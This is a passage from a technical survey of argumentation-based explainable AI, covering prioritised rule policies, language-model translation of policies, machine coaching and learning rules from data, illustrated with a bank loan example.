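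The method of inference also affects the explanation. Under Michael's definition, R2 blocks R1 even when R3 overrides R2, so R3 is the only reason for approving an applicant with a guarantor. In Dung's theory, R3 defends the income argument, which becomes a second reason for approval. The decision is the same, but an applicant who later lost her guarantor could get the wrong idea of how much her income had mattered.

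### Adding a rule without rewriting the others

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the term elaboration tolerance for the ease with which people can add to or change what a system represents without starting over. Prudens does well by this standard. To let ten years of punctual rent payments outweigh a short credit history, the bank only has to add one line at the end:

- `R4 :: short_history, rent_record implies approve`

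R4 outranks R2, and the earlier rules are unchanged. The bank can use the same technique to repair a flaw in R3, which approves a loan for someone with a guarantor and no income. A new rule, `R5 :: -income_ok implies -approve`, refuses such applicants. R5 works only if the context includes the fact that the income is insufficient. If the bank has no information about income, R3 still approves the loan, so adding `income_ok` to the body of R3 is safer.

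Michael proves that one can always update a policy of prioritised rules by adding rules, without deleting any. In *Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019), the added rules come from a person who answers the system's reasons with counterarguments.

A rule at the end of the list also outranks rules that its author may not have considered. Suppose the bank adds `R6 :: fraud_alert implies -approve` and, a year later, `R7 :: existing_customer implies approve`. Whoever wrote R7 wanted to help loyal customers with short histories, but the rule also overrides the fraud alert. A list of 300 rules ranks all 44,850 pairs of them, whether or not anyone has thought about each pair. Michael cites a study in which people who wrote and revised rules for understanding stories rarely used priorities. If loan officers behave similarly, many accidental rankings will stay in place until a case exposes them. The bank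 could catch some of them if its software showed which earlier rules each new rule would override.

### Explicit priorities, duties and burdens of proof

Gorgias avoids accidental rankings because its priorities are rules, which an applicant can dispute directly. In Prudens, the bank would handle a guarantor in default by writing a more specific rule with the default in its body, and the rule's place in the list would determine its rank. Gorgias requires more work from the policy author and reports a dilemma when equally strong rules conflict. Under Michael's definition, two unranked rules that conflict both drop out, so the result looks like an abstention from outside. This never happens with a complete list of rules like the loan policy, because one of any two rules always comes later.

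*Arg-tuProlog* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2020), a tool based on the programming language Prolog, also uses named rules with explicit priorities. A policy author would write `r2 : short_history => -approve` and add `sup(r2, r1)` to give r2 priority over r1. The tool builds a graph of the arguments and uses Dung's grounded semantics to classify each one as accepted, rejected or undecided.

Arg-tuProlog also has notation for obligations and permissions. The rule `r4 : short_history => o(ask_guarantor)` would oblige the bank's staff to ask about a guarantor whenever a credit history is short. In Prudens, an author could express this duty with an ordinary atom such as `must_ask`, but Arg-tuProlog has built-in rules for how obligations, prohibitions and permissions relate to one another.

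Arg-tuProlog can also represent the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In one of Pisano and colleagues' examples, a doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless he shows that he was not negligent. Following the medical guidelines would show this, but nobody can establish whether he did. The question would stay undecided without a burden of persuasion, but if the doctor bears the burden, his claim fails and he is liable. In a dispute over a missed payment, a policy could likewise place the burden on the bank, so that conflicting evidence would count in the applicant's favour.

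### Translating sentences with a second policy

Most loan officers and applicants do not write formal rules. Building on their 2021 method, Ioannou and Michael translate English advice into Prudens rules with a second Prudens policy, which they call a translation policy. Software first labels the words in a sentence and the grammatical relations between them. The translation policy then takes these labels as its context and produces a rule as its conclusion.

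In one example, an imaginary user gives advice to a self-driving car. The first version of the translation policy turns "If signs are blurry, activate ESP" (a traction control system) into a rule about any object that counts as an ESP. After an expert adds more specific rules for named things and a conflict declaration, the result becomes `blurry(X1), sign(X1) implies !activate(esp)`, where the exclamation mark indicates an action. When the user says "engage the lights", the translation fails because the car has no action called "engage", so the expert adds a rule that treats "engage" as "activate".

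The translation policy grows to ten expressions and handles four sentences. Ioannou and Michael report no accuracy figure, and they restrict the advice to one simple condition and one command, without pronouns or negation. R3 would be too complex because it has two conditions. The expert also has to write the translation rules in logic, so the method still requires formal skill, but from the expert rather than the user. The benefit is that a person can trace a wrong translation to a particular rule and correct it.

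### Translating a policy with a language model

Large language models accept much freer wording. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, combine one with COGNICA, a web-based reasoning system built on Gorgias. The original COGNICA, which *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes, served mainly to test a theory of how people reason with conditional sentences. It accepts a controlled natural language, meaning English restricted to fixed sentence patterns. In that language, the loan policy could read:

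- IF the income is sufficient THEN approve UNLESS the credit history is short IN SUCH CASES refuse.
- IF the credit history is short and there is a guarantor THEN ALWAYS approve.

The wording determines the priorities. A sentence with ALWAYS is stronger than a plain one, which is stronger than one with MAYBE, and a condition introduced by ONLY IF outranks an ordinary IF. The language model translates the original policy into these patterns. A person then checks the translation, which doesn't require reading formal logic, and Gorgias does the reasoning.

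Koumi and Kakas tested the translation step on 550 policies written by several language models. Most of the policies were two or three sentences long. OpenAI's o3-mini translated them, and a manual review found that 203 of the translations (37%) needed changes. Translations of longer policies needed changes more often.

The most common difficulty was that the original text did not state how strong a condition was. Among policies that combined ordinary conditions with strong ones, 91% of the translations needed correction. For example, a bank might write, "We lend to people with a short history if someone guarantees the loan." Because this sentence has no word like "always", the model could translate it as a plain IF sentence. Approval and refusal would then be equally strong, and the policy would produce a dilemma for an applicant with a guarantor, although the bank meant to approve her loan.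 Such mistakes are hard to spot because each translated sentence looks right by itself.

Koumi and Kakas used two standard models that turn text into vectors to measure how similar each translation was in meaning to its original. This did not help much, because roughly 35% to 40% of translations needed correction whether the similarity was high or low. Their formal analysis seems more useful for this kind of error, since it searches the translated policy for cases that lead to a dilemma. In a policy about office requests, it finds that the rules support both accepting and returning a manager's request that lacks the necessary approvals. The developer can then decide which rule should prevail.

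The error rate probably overstates the problem for current models, since o3-mini dates from early 2025. But language models wrote the test policies, and an actual lending manual may be longer and less orderly.

COGNICA also treats missing information differently from Prudens. It can support any statement with a hypothetical argument, which needs no premises but is weaker than any other argument for the opposite. For the applicant with the lost guarantor, it could assume that she has one, answer "maybe", and list the guarantor as the fact to check. The bank would still need the rule about guarantors, but it would not have to declare in advance which facts might be missing.

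Koumi and Kakas compared this behaviour with that of o3-mini on 80 questions. In 26 of them a necessary condition was unknown, in 27 an exception was unknown, and in 27 two equally strong rules conflicted. COGNICA answered "maybe" every time, while o3-mini did so in 40% of cases, and in 41% with more reasoning effort. The two therefore reason differently, but o3-mini's definite answers were not necessarily all mistakes. When an exception is unknown, one can reasonably follow the general rule until someone establishes the exception, as Prudens does. For a loan refusal, "maybe" is the better answer, provided the bank then asks the applicant. If the policy has dozens of exceptions, however, the bank could end up asking each applicant dozens of questions.

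### Compiling instructions without argumentation

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns written instructions into a program instead of a list of prioritised rules. A small language model answers narrow questions about a case, most of them yes-or-no. Ordinary functions handle exact tasks such as counting words, and Python code combines the answers into a verdict.

The search for a good program starts with a single question that contains all the instructions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the current program on labelled examples, traces each wrong verdict to a question or to the code, and revises the program. It also writes new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the instructions, either because a question no longer matches the clause it stands for or because the code omits a clause or combines clauses wrongly. A separate "teacher" run of the model labels each new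 example without seeing the intended label, and the example enters the training set only if the two labels agree. The search runs for at most eight rounds.

Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. In *Coaching*, the task is to decide whether an automated critic judged a fitness message correctly (71 test cases). In *Escalation*, it is to decide whether a customer-support agent handed a customer over to a human if and only if the customer had raised the same unresolved request at least three times (286 cases). *Plan* involves checking a research agent's plan against three requirements (81 cases), and *Tile-match* involves identifying which items on a screen a user means (124 cases). Scores are the share of correct verdicts, except for Tile-match, where they are the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of items.

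| Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, full instructions | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, AFlow | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, same SCOPE programs | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, full instructions | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

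AFlow is an earlier method that searches for a sequence of model calls. SCOPE brought a weak model close to a much stronger one on three of the tasks, and its verdicts were steadier. Over five runs of Tile-match, 5% to 7% of the answers changed at least once when DeepSeek or a Qwen model ran the programs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. An applicant could reasonably object to a system that might decide differently if the bank ran it again. Without the specially written examples, accuracy fell by about four to six percentage points on three tasks and did not change on Escalation.

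These scores are not comparable with LLM-COGNICA's 37% correction rate. Koumi and Kakas counted policies that needed any change, and a policy with one misplaced priority may still decide most cases correctly. Mazza and Levi counted individual verdicts, so a program can score well even if it mishandles a rare exception. This makes accuracy a seriously flawed measure for contestation, because an applicant's whole case may rest on that exception.

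Mazza and Levi argue that rule-based formalisms capture real instructions poorly, since those instructions often involve counting or repeating a check. For example, an escalation rule based on "the same request three times, in any wording" would be hard to express in Prudens without calling an outside function. Their tests included two rule-like methods, a checklist that counts "yes" answers and a set of weighted rules. SCOPE clearly beat both, but neither has exceptions with priorities, so we cannot infer from the results how an argumentation policy would have done.

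Unlike Prudens and COGNICA, SCOPE also establishes facts from long and messy documents. A bank could use SCOPE's narrow questions to find out whether an application mentions a guarantor, then include the answer in the context given to a policy.

A record of the questions and answers shows how a SCOPE program reached each verdict. But the exceptions are written as branches in the code, and the program keeps no list of defeated reasons and their priorities. To add the rule on rent payments, a programmer would have to find the right branch and test the change. Mazza and Levi also acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the stronger model interprets the instructions, and that verifying such programs remains an open problem.

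### Do large policies stay readable?

Markos and colleagues propose several measures of a policy's complexity. Policy size is the number of rules, and rule width is the average number of atoms in a rule's body. The flip count is the number of times consecutive rules switch between supporting a conclusion and opposing it. Stack depth is the average number of layers of increasingly specific exceptions. The original loan policy has a size of 3, a width of 4/3 and a flip count of 2. Its stack depth is 1.5, because R3 is an exception to R2 while R1 stands alone. Markos and colleagues use these measures to describe how hard a policy is to learn and to reason with, so tests with human readers would be needed to show which measures predict whether people understand it.

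The flip count and stack depth are likely to matter more than size. Three hundred rules that all support refusal are tedious to read but easy to understand, since any one of them is enough to refuse. If approvals and refusals alternate, readers can't tell what a rule does without checking the later rules that might override it. For the twentieth rule in a list of 300, that means checking 280 rules.

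An explanation of one decision can be short. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs only the rule that decided her case, the rules it defeated, and the stronger rules that would have helped her. This explanation doesn't show how the policy treats recent immigrants as a group, or whether a proposed rule would harm other applicants. Finding out would require running the policy on many cases or using software to search it for conflicts.

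The names in a policy also affect how readable it is. Ioannou and Michael's translation policy has only ten expressions, but a reader needs some linguistics to understand terms such as `siclause` and `advcl`. A lending policy full of internal product codes would be just as hard for an applicant to follow.

Koumi and Kakas suggest dividing a translated policy into levels that people can check separately. In the loan policy, one level could determine whether an income is sufficient, and another could use that result to determine whether to grant the loan. An applicant who disputes how the bank assessed her income would then need to read only the first level. The bank would still have to test the whole policy after changing it, because a new rule about income can reverse loan decisions that the rule's author never considered.

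## Teaching a policy through counterarguments

A loan officer who can't write out a complete lending policy may still be able to say what is wrong with a particular decision. Michael designed machine coaching around this ability. A person, called the coach, reviews the system's decisions and the reasons for them, and objects to whatever seems wrong. The system turns each objection into a rule that takes priority over every existing rule it conflicts with. Michael relies on a finding by the psychologist Mercier that people are lazy when they argue for their own views but assess other people's arguments carefully.

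### Building the loan policy in three rounds

Suppose the bank starts with an empty policy and a loan officer acts as the coach.

1. The first applicant has a sufficient income and a long credit history. The system has no rules, so it abstains. The officer says that her income is a reason to lend to her, and the system adds `R1 :: income_ok implies approve`.
2. The second applicant has a sufficient income but a short credit history. The system approves the loan and cites R1. The officer objects that a short history is a reason to refuse, and the system adds `R2 :: short_history implies -approve`, which outranks R1.
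3. The third applicant also has a guarantor. The system refuses the loan and cites R2. The officer objects that a guarantor makes up for a short history, and the system adds `R3 :: short_history, guarantor implies approve`, which outranks R2.

This is the same policy the bank wrote by hand, but the officer never had to think of the exceptions in advance. The order of the objections can matter. If the officer had mentioned guarantors before short histories, R2 would have been added last and outranked R3. The system would then have refused the next applicant with a guarantor, and the officer would have had to repeat R3 to move it back to the top.

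Michael's example is an assistant that handles phone calls. It silences a call during a meeting, and the user asks why. The assistant answers that the call came at 11:30 on a Tuesday morning, while the user was in a meeting, and names the three rules from which it concluded that it may not interrupt. The user replies that the assistant may interrupt when their spouse calls, and this becomes a new rule.

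A program that only observed which calls the user accepted would need several examples to learn this, and it could learn the wrong rule. If the spouse called only at night, during a trip abroad, the program might learn a rule that lets anyone call at night.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

In a later article about coaching, Michael calls a decision functionally valid if it is the right decision, and structurally valid if the reasons for it are right. The coach can ask for the reasons even when the decision is correct.

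*Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (Michael, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist. The passengers assume it meant to avoid the cyclist. When they ask, the car explains that it left the factory exactly a year ago and swerved to celebrate its birthday. The swerve was the right action, but nobody would trust the car to do the same next time.

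The loan system can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its policy contains only R1, and an applicant has a sufficient income, a short credit history and a guarantor. The system approves the loan because of the income. An officer who checks only the decision will accept it, and the system will go on to lend to people with short histories and no guarantor. If the officer also reads the reason, they will see that credit history played no part and can add the missing rules immediately.

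The officer can also question the steps that lead to a decision. If the system approves a loan because the applicant's income is sufficient, the officer can ask why the income counts as sufficient. Suppose the system cites a recent payslip, but the applicant's contract has since ended. The officer can then object to the conclusion about income, which corrects every later decision that depends on that conclusion.

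Reading the reasons for every decision would take much of the officer's time. Michael suggests alternating between a phase in which the system makes decisions and a phase in which the coach examines some of them. Where people can establish objectively that a decision was wrong, a certain number of mistakes could trigger the second phase. This would work badly for loans, because a bank finds out when a borrower defaults but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer would mostly correct mistaken approvals, and the policy would keep getting stricter. To avoid this, the bank would have to review a sample of refusals too.

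### Objections, labels and retraining

*Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) places coaching between programming and supervised learning. A programmer has to write the rules, while in supervised learning a person only labels cases with the right decision. A coach has to recognise mistakes, and the system revises its policy in response. One objection can also replace many labels. For example, "A guarantor makes up for a short history" determines the decision on every future application with a guarantor and a short history, unless a stronger rule applies.

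*Argument-based machine learning* also lets people give reasons, by attaching an argument to a training example, such as "approve, because there is a guarantor". *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports that such arguments have greatly improved learning in several domains. But an expert supplies the arguments in advance, without knowing what the system has got wrong. A coach sees the system's current reasons first and can respond to the particular step that needs correcting.

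Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, lets people respond to a system's reasons. As Markos and colleagues note, it treats the learning program as a black box and uses a separate method, such as LIME, to explain the output. The model has no rules that a correction could be added to, so the system uses the correction to create more labelled examples and retrains the model.

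Suppose the explanation shows that the model refused an applicant because of her postcode. If the officer replies that postcodes are irrelevant, the system could add copies of her application with different postcodes, all labelled "approve", to the training data. The retrained model will probably rely less on postcodes, but the officer can't look inside it to check. In machine coaching, the officer's objection becomes part of the policy word for word. Explanatory interactive learning has the advantage of working with powerful black-box models, including those that recognise images, a task where people would struggle to put their knowledge into rules.

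Michael expects the best results when a program first learns general knowledge from data and people then correct it through coaching. He left testing this to a future study.

### What the learning guarantee promises

Machine coaching has a mathematical guarantee that Michael adapted from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A program that learns from a random sample cannot be guaranteed to produce a perfect result, because the sample may lack rare kinds of cases or, with bad luck, be unrepresentative as a whole. PAC learning therefore requires that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the program produces an approximately correct result, meaning one with an error rate of at most ε on new cases. The program's running time may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

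In machine coaching, an error is a case in which the coach would object. Let x be a case, h(x) the rules that the system gives as its reasons, and f(x, h(x)) the coach's reply. A policy is (1 − ε)-approximately conformant if

Pr[f(x, h(x)) = "no objection"] ≥ 1 − ε

when x comes from the same probability distribution as the cases used for coaching. Michael's theorem states that an efficient learner can find such a policy with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as the coach follows a protocol with four kinds of objection:

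- *Unrecognized*: the system used a rule that is not in the coach's own policy.
- *Superfluous*: the system cited a rule that contributes nothing to its argument.
- *Incomplete*: the system left out a rule that the coach would have relied on.
- *Indefensible*: the coach has a counterargument to the system's reasons, and nothing that the coach accepts can answer it.

The system deletes unrecognized and superfluous rules. It adds missing rules and counterarguments, and gives them priority over the rules they conflict with. It stops when the coach has not objected for a certain number of cases in a row.

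Suppose ε is 5% and δ is 1%. A policy with more than 5% of decisions that the coach would object to has less than a 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, chance of getting through a run of 90 random cases without an objection. But each new version of the policy has its own chance of passing by luck. If there may be up to 20 versions, a run of 149 cases is long enough to keep the total risk below 1%. The officer might therefore give only a few pieces of advice but would have to read the reasons for well over a hundred decisions.

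The guarantee assumes that the coach has a fixed target policy. The officer doesn't need to be able to write it down, but must judge every case by it. If the bank tightens its lending halfway through, the officer's earlier silence no longer counts as agreement. The rules of the target policy must also fit into a single order from weakest to strongest, as in a Prudens list, so its priorities can't be circular. Finally, new cases must resemble the coached ones, so the guarantee would lapse if a recession changed who applies for loans.

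The coach's advice must also be suitable, which means the officer must object whenever the protocol provides a reason to, and may only offer rules from the target policy. A tired officer who lets a bad decision pass breaks the first condition.

Even advice that follows the protocol can be unhelpful. Suppose the system has learned R1 and R2 and refuses an applicant who has a sufficient income, a short history and a guarantor. In the officer's own policy, R3 defeats R2 and so reinstates R1, so the officer could object that either R1 or R3 is missing from the system's reasons. If the officer names R1, the system moves it above R2 and starts to approve applicants with short histories and no guarantor. The officer then has to put R2 back above R1, which makes the system refuse applicants like the first one again. If the officer always named R1, this cycle would never end. Michael only sketches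 the proof and doesn't address this possibility, so a full proof would need a stricter protocol or a better learner.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with the coach. This is deliberate, because Michael wants the system's explanations to convince a particular user. If a loan officer is prejudiced against some applicants, a successfully learned policy will reproduce that prejudice, though others will be able to read the rule. The remaining errors may all affect the same people. If recent immigrants make up 3% of applicants, a policy could disagree with the officer on all of their cases and still meet a 5% error limit.

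### Tests with algorithmic coaches

Markos and colleagues tested machine coaching in 2022 with computer programs as coaches. They generated 132 target policies over 20 atoms, varying the policies' size, flip count and other measures of complexity. They kept the task simple by using rules that did not form chains and contexts that specified whether each atom was true or false.

For each target policy, they drew 1,000 random contexts, labelled them with the policy's decisions and discarded those on which it abstained. They gave the coach 70% of the remaining cases as examples and used the other 30% to evaluate the learner. They used another 500 unlabelled contexts for coaching. The coach had no access to the target policy, much like a person who has experience of many cases but cannot state the policy behind them.

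The researchers compared four coaches:

- The full-path coach learns a decision tree from its examples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers lead along a path to a decision. When the tree and the learner disagree about a case, the coach offers a rule that contains every condition on the path.
- The short-path coach also uses a decision tree, but it cuts the path off as early as it can without changing the decision. The rule must still be more specific than the learner's own reason.
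- The forest coach trains 20 trees, each on a random 10% of the examples, and lets them vote. From the paths that agree with the majority, it chooses the one that applies to the fewest examples.
- The evolutionary coach starts with a rule that contains the whole context. It then tries removing conditions and favours versions that improve the learner's decisions on the examples.

The table shows the average results at the end of coaching.

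| Coach | Correct on evaluation cases | Wrong | Abstained | Correct on the coach's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 93% | about 3% | 4% | 96% |
| Short path | 93% | 6% | 1% | 96% |
| Forest | 84% | 13% | 3% | 85% |
| Evolutionary | 80% | 19% | 1% | 94% |

About 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for fairly good performance, although some runs continued well beyond that.

The full-path coach gives narrow but reliable rules. Its learner made few mistakes at any stage and gradually replaced abstentions with correct decisions. The short-path coach gives broader rules, so its learner's abstentions fell faster, but it made more mistakes. Later advice corrected most of these mistakes, and the learner ended up with a more compact policy.

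With the other two coaches, the learner also quickly stopped abstaining, but many of its mistakes persisted. Markos and colleagues think each new piece of advice probably introduced nearly as many errors as it removed. The learned policies became larger than the target policies, whereas the policies learned from the single-tree coaches stayed smaller. The evolutionary coach seems to have fitted its advice too closely to its examples, since the learner did much worse on new cases.

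Markos and colleagues link the weaker results to the fact that the forest and evolutionary coaches ignore the learner's reasons. The comparison does not really support this, because by their description the full-path coach also ignores those reasons and only checks whether the decisions match. Only the short-path coach uses the reasons, and it did not achieve more correct decisions.

With the single-tree coaches, the learner's accuracy unexpectedly fell to 89% when the target policy had few flips, although such policies have a simpler structure. The researchers had expected the similar drop, to 88%, for policies with many consecutive rules for the same decision.

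The experiments do not test structural validity, because no coach objects when a decision is right but the reasons for it are wrong. They also do not show that coaching works better than learning directly from examples. The two best coaches had already learned a decision tree from labelled data, and a bank with such data could just use the tree. Markos and colleagues planned to compare coaching with programs that learn prioritised rules from data.

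### People as coaches

Markos and colleagues used programs rather than people as coaches for three reasons. First, most people cannot express their advice in formal logic, and software for translating it was not yet reliable. Second, people cannot reveal their target policy, so the researchers would have had nothing to compare the learned policy with. Third, people get tired over many rounds and may become inconsistent, especially if they have to follow someone else's policy when coaching. These are good reasons for starting with programs, but a bank would face all three difficulties with its loan officers.

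No one seems to have published a controlled study with human coaches since then. Ioannou and Michael have worked on the first difficulty with their parser for English advice, and people can improve the parser through coaching too. *Call assistant* (Παπαδόπουλος, 2021) describes a voice-operated version of the phone assistant. The closest thing to a trial with people is an earlier master's thesis, *Application of the machine coaching paradigm on chess coaching* (Markos, 2020). It presents an interface for people and a chess program to exchange explanations, along with feedback from professional players and chess coaches. Such feedback can improve the interface, but it does not measure how good a policy the experts' advice would produce.

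A study could avoid the second difficulty by measuring what the guarantee covers. After coaching ends, researchers could show the coach new decisions and count the objections, without needing to know the target policy.

Results from algorithmic coaches may not carry over to human coaches. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and AI models learned to play games with written advice. The models learned better from advice written by a model than from advice written by people, even when the model based its advice on how people had played. This suggests that the wording and selection of the advice mattered, not just the experience behind it. A human coach might therefore need more than 10 to 20 pieces of advice.

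### Mistaken and conflicting advice

Michael does not assume that advice is always right. A new rule may lead to bad decisions later, and the coach can then object again. But this only works if a case comes up that exposes the mistake and the coach notices it. Until then, a rule like the one that let existing customers bypass a fraud alert would stay in force.

Coaches may also be too ready to accept a system's reasons. Michael gives the example of a program that crops a black girl out of a class photo and explains that the photo is for the yearbook of a boys' school. This may be a good reason, but Michael warns that people may accept such an explanation because they don't want to admit the decision was biased. A loan officer who has worked with a system for months could easily do the same.

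Disagreement between coaches is harder to deal with. Suppose one officer thinks a guarantor makes up for a short credit history and another does not. Each time one of them objects, the system gives that officer's rule top priority. If the two officers review cases at random and equally often, the reviewer will disagree with the latest rule in about half of the cases with a short history and a guarantor, however long the coaching lasts. Whether such an applicant gets a loan will depend on which officer objected last. The guarantee doesn't apply, because no single target policy matches both officers' judgments.

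*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) simulates a machine and a human exchanging arguments about a disputed conclusion. When the machine gave every argument it learned the highest possible weight, the two sides resolved more of their conflicts, but the machine persuaded the human less often. Deferring to the other side makes agreement easier to reach, even when that side is wrong.

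A system could instead take into account who gives the advice. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) points out that an adversary could manipulate a system with false advice, and concludes that the system needs to model how credible its experts are. Machine coaching as Michael defines it has no such model, so a trainee's objection outranks the rules a senior manager taught the system the day before. An applicant who could coach the system could approve her own loan, so the bank also has to decide who may change the rules.

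Since every objection becomes a separate rule, the bank could record who proposed it and when. Software could then detect when two officers keep overriding each other. It could leave their rules unranked, as Gorgias allows, and ask a manager to set the priority instead of letting the latest rule win. It could also rerun past cases with each new rule and show the officer which decisions would change. Both measures would slow coaching but catch many mistakes before they affected an applicant.

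Michael recommends machine coaching for repetitive everyday tasks in which preferences differ from person to person and mistakes are not critical. The phone assistant fits well, since users who give it bad advice mostly harm themselves. In lending, the officer's bad advice harms the applicant. A bank would do better to use coaching to draft a policy, and have other people check the draft before it is used on real cases.

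## Learning argumentation policies from data

A bank with thousands of old loan files can have a program draft a policy from them and let people correct the draft, so a coach does not need to supply every rule. But any pattern the program finds will have exceptions, and some will turn up only after the bank starts using the policy.

### Generalisations as arguments

Kakas and Michael, in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with the philosopher Charles Peirce's example of a bag of beans. Every bean drawn so far has been white, so we conclude that every bean in the bag is white. Then we draw a black one. In classical logic our conclusion is now false and we have to drop it, although it may still be right about most of the beans. Kakas and Michael would keep it as an argument, in which coming from this bag is a reason to expect a bean to be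 white. If we then notice that the small beans are black, we have a second argument, which defeats the first for small beans because its condition is more specific.

Suppose the wrinkled beans are green. We then have one argument that a small, wrinkled bean is black and another that it is green, with no priority between them. Kakas and Michael consider such a dilemma useful because the program can show both arguments to a person or ask for more examples of small, wrinkled beans.

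A learning program therefore has to find priorities as well as rules. It can prefer the more specific rule, learn priorities from the data, or take them from an expert. In the loan policy, the rule on short histories with a guarantor is more specific than the rule on short histories alone, so it takes priority. Specificity can't rank the rule on sufficient income against the rule on short histories, because neither condition contains the other. If the bank refused most past applicants who had both a sufficient income and a short history, the program can give the short-history rule priority, though the bank's past decisions may not be the ones it should make.

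The files may also be incomplete. If loan officers often knew about a guarantor but never entered the name, many applicants with short histories would have got loans for no recorded reason, and a program might learn that short histories don't matter. Abductive concept learning, a method by Kakas and Fabrizio Riguzzi, lets a program assume missing facts that would explain an example. In one illustration, the program learns that a father is a male parent, although the data omit the sex of one father, David, so it assumes that he is male. It also learns that nobody is both male and female, so it can't assume that Kathy, who is listed as female, is male. A bank's program could assume the missing guarantors in the same way. But it could also assume a guarantor where the loan was a real exception, so someone would have to check a sample of its assumptions against the paper files.

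### Reasons from experts

Argument-based machine learning, which Možina, Žabkar and Bratko described in 2007, extends CN2, an older program that learns if-then rules from a table of past cases. CN2 searches for conditions that separate one outcome from another but has no way to check whether they make sense, so in the extension an expert attaches reasons to some of the cases.

Suppose a small table lists three loan applicants. Two are from the north of the city and were approved, one with a guarantor and one with a long credit history. The third is from the south, has neither, and was refused. The simplest rule that fits is to approve people from the north. The expert then explains that the first applicant got her loan because she had a guarantor. A rule now counts as covering her case only if its conditions include a guarantor. The rule about the north no longer covers her case, so the program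 learns to approve applicants with a guarantor.

The expert comments on only a few cases, usually those the program keeps getting wrong. Možina and colleagues tested the method on three benchmark datasets from the public UCI repository, and researchers have also applied it to law and medicine. The finished rules never leave a dilemma, because CN2 settles conflicts by the order of its rules or by statistics from the training data. An applicant with good reasons on both sides would get an answer without learning how close the decision was.

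### ArgEML and the medical studies

ArgEML produces a Gorgias policy, so it can leave dilemmas open. Prentzas (2023), in *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning ArgEML*, describes three steps:

1. The user or another program chooses the relevant features.
2. ArgEML selects a small set of arguments that together cover most cases. It can build them from the data or take them from an existing model, such as a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote.
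3. It repeatedly looks for wrong predictions and dilemmas, and revises the arguments and priorities to reduce both.

In one test, ArgEML learned from artificial data whether people stay at home or go to work. The data had ten yes-or-no features, c1 to c10. Its explanation for one case amounts to these rules:

- a1: c7 = 0 ⇒ work
- a2: c8 = 0 ⇒ home
- p1: c3 = 0 ⇒ a1 > a2
- p2: c1 = 0 ⇒ a2 > a1
- q1: c4 = 0 ⇒ p1 > p2

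All five conditions hold, so the prediction is "work". If c4 were 1, the two priorities would conflict and the case would become a dilemma. Someone who disagreed with the prediction could therefore see that c4 is worth checking.

Prentzas measures the quality of a policy with a formula that counts definite predictions and dilemmas separately:

learning assessment = (correct definite predictions + w × dilemmas) / all predictions

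With two possible outcomes, w can be one-half, the average accuracy of guessing. Definite accuracy is a separate measure that excludes dilemmas and gives the share of definite predictions that are correct.

The main medical test used data on 200 patients from ACSRS, a study of stroke risk in people with narrowed neck arteries. ArgEML started from extracted rules with at most two conditions each. On the 40 patients Prentzas set aside for testing, a random forest classified 78% correctly. ArgEML had a definite accuracy of 77% and a learning assessment of 71%. If w was one-half, ArgEML's figures fit only one outcome: 24 correct predictions, 7 wrong ones and 9 dilemmas. The random forest got about 31 right and 9 wrong.

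Prentzas compares the 77% with the 78%, which favors ArgEML because the random forest had to classify every patient. A fairer test would let the random forest skip its nine least certain patients too. The dilemmas can still help a doctor, since they show who needs another examination. ArgEML also groups patients by the explanation for their prediction. In the largest group, with 44 patients, 96% of the predictions were correct, while 11 patients in smaller groups were left in dilemma. A doctor could use a new patient's group to judge how far to trust the prediction.

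On a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers, ArgEML classified 93% of the test cases correctly and left no dilemmas. The random forest classified 90% correctly, which is one flower fewer.

Prentzas, Kakas, Pattichis and others applied argumentation to stroke prediction in *Integrating machine learning with symbolic reasoning to build an explainable ai model* (2019). Prentzas's thesis, *Advancing AI explainability with an argumentation-based machine learning approach and its application*, adds data on endometrial cancer and brain aneurysms. It reports accuracy comparable to that of two standard methods, random forests and support vector machines. It also describes ArgEML's explanations as similar to those medical experts would give one another. Such explanations are more useful to doctors than to patients, who would need everyday terms.

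### Learning rules and their exceptions

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) can express exceptions without priorities. A rule can depend on an assumption, and every assumption has a contrary. An argument attacks another by establishing the contrary of one of its assumptions. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024), in *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP*, present a program that learns such rules from background facts and from positive and negative examples. It uses four transformations:

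- *Rote learning* adds a fact about one individual.
- *Folding* makes a rule more general. If H ← B₁, B₂ and K ← B₁ are both rules, where the arrow means "if", the program can replace the first with H ← K, B₂.
- *Assumption introduction* adds an assumption to a rule so that the rule can have exceptions.
- *Fact subsumption* deletes a memorised fact that the other rules have made unnecessary.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all have sufficient incomes. Ben and Cleo have short credit histories, and Cleo has a guarantor. The bank lent to Ana and Cleo but not to Ben. The program could learn a policy as follows:

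1. It memorises that Ana and Cleo got loans.
2. It folds the fact about Ana into `loan(X) ← income_ok(X)`. This rule would also give Ben a loan.
3. It therefore adds an assumption, which gives `loan(X) ← income_ok(X), a1(X)`, and memorises `contrary_a1` for Ben. Since the rule covers Cleo, it deletes the separate fact about her.
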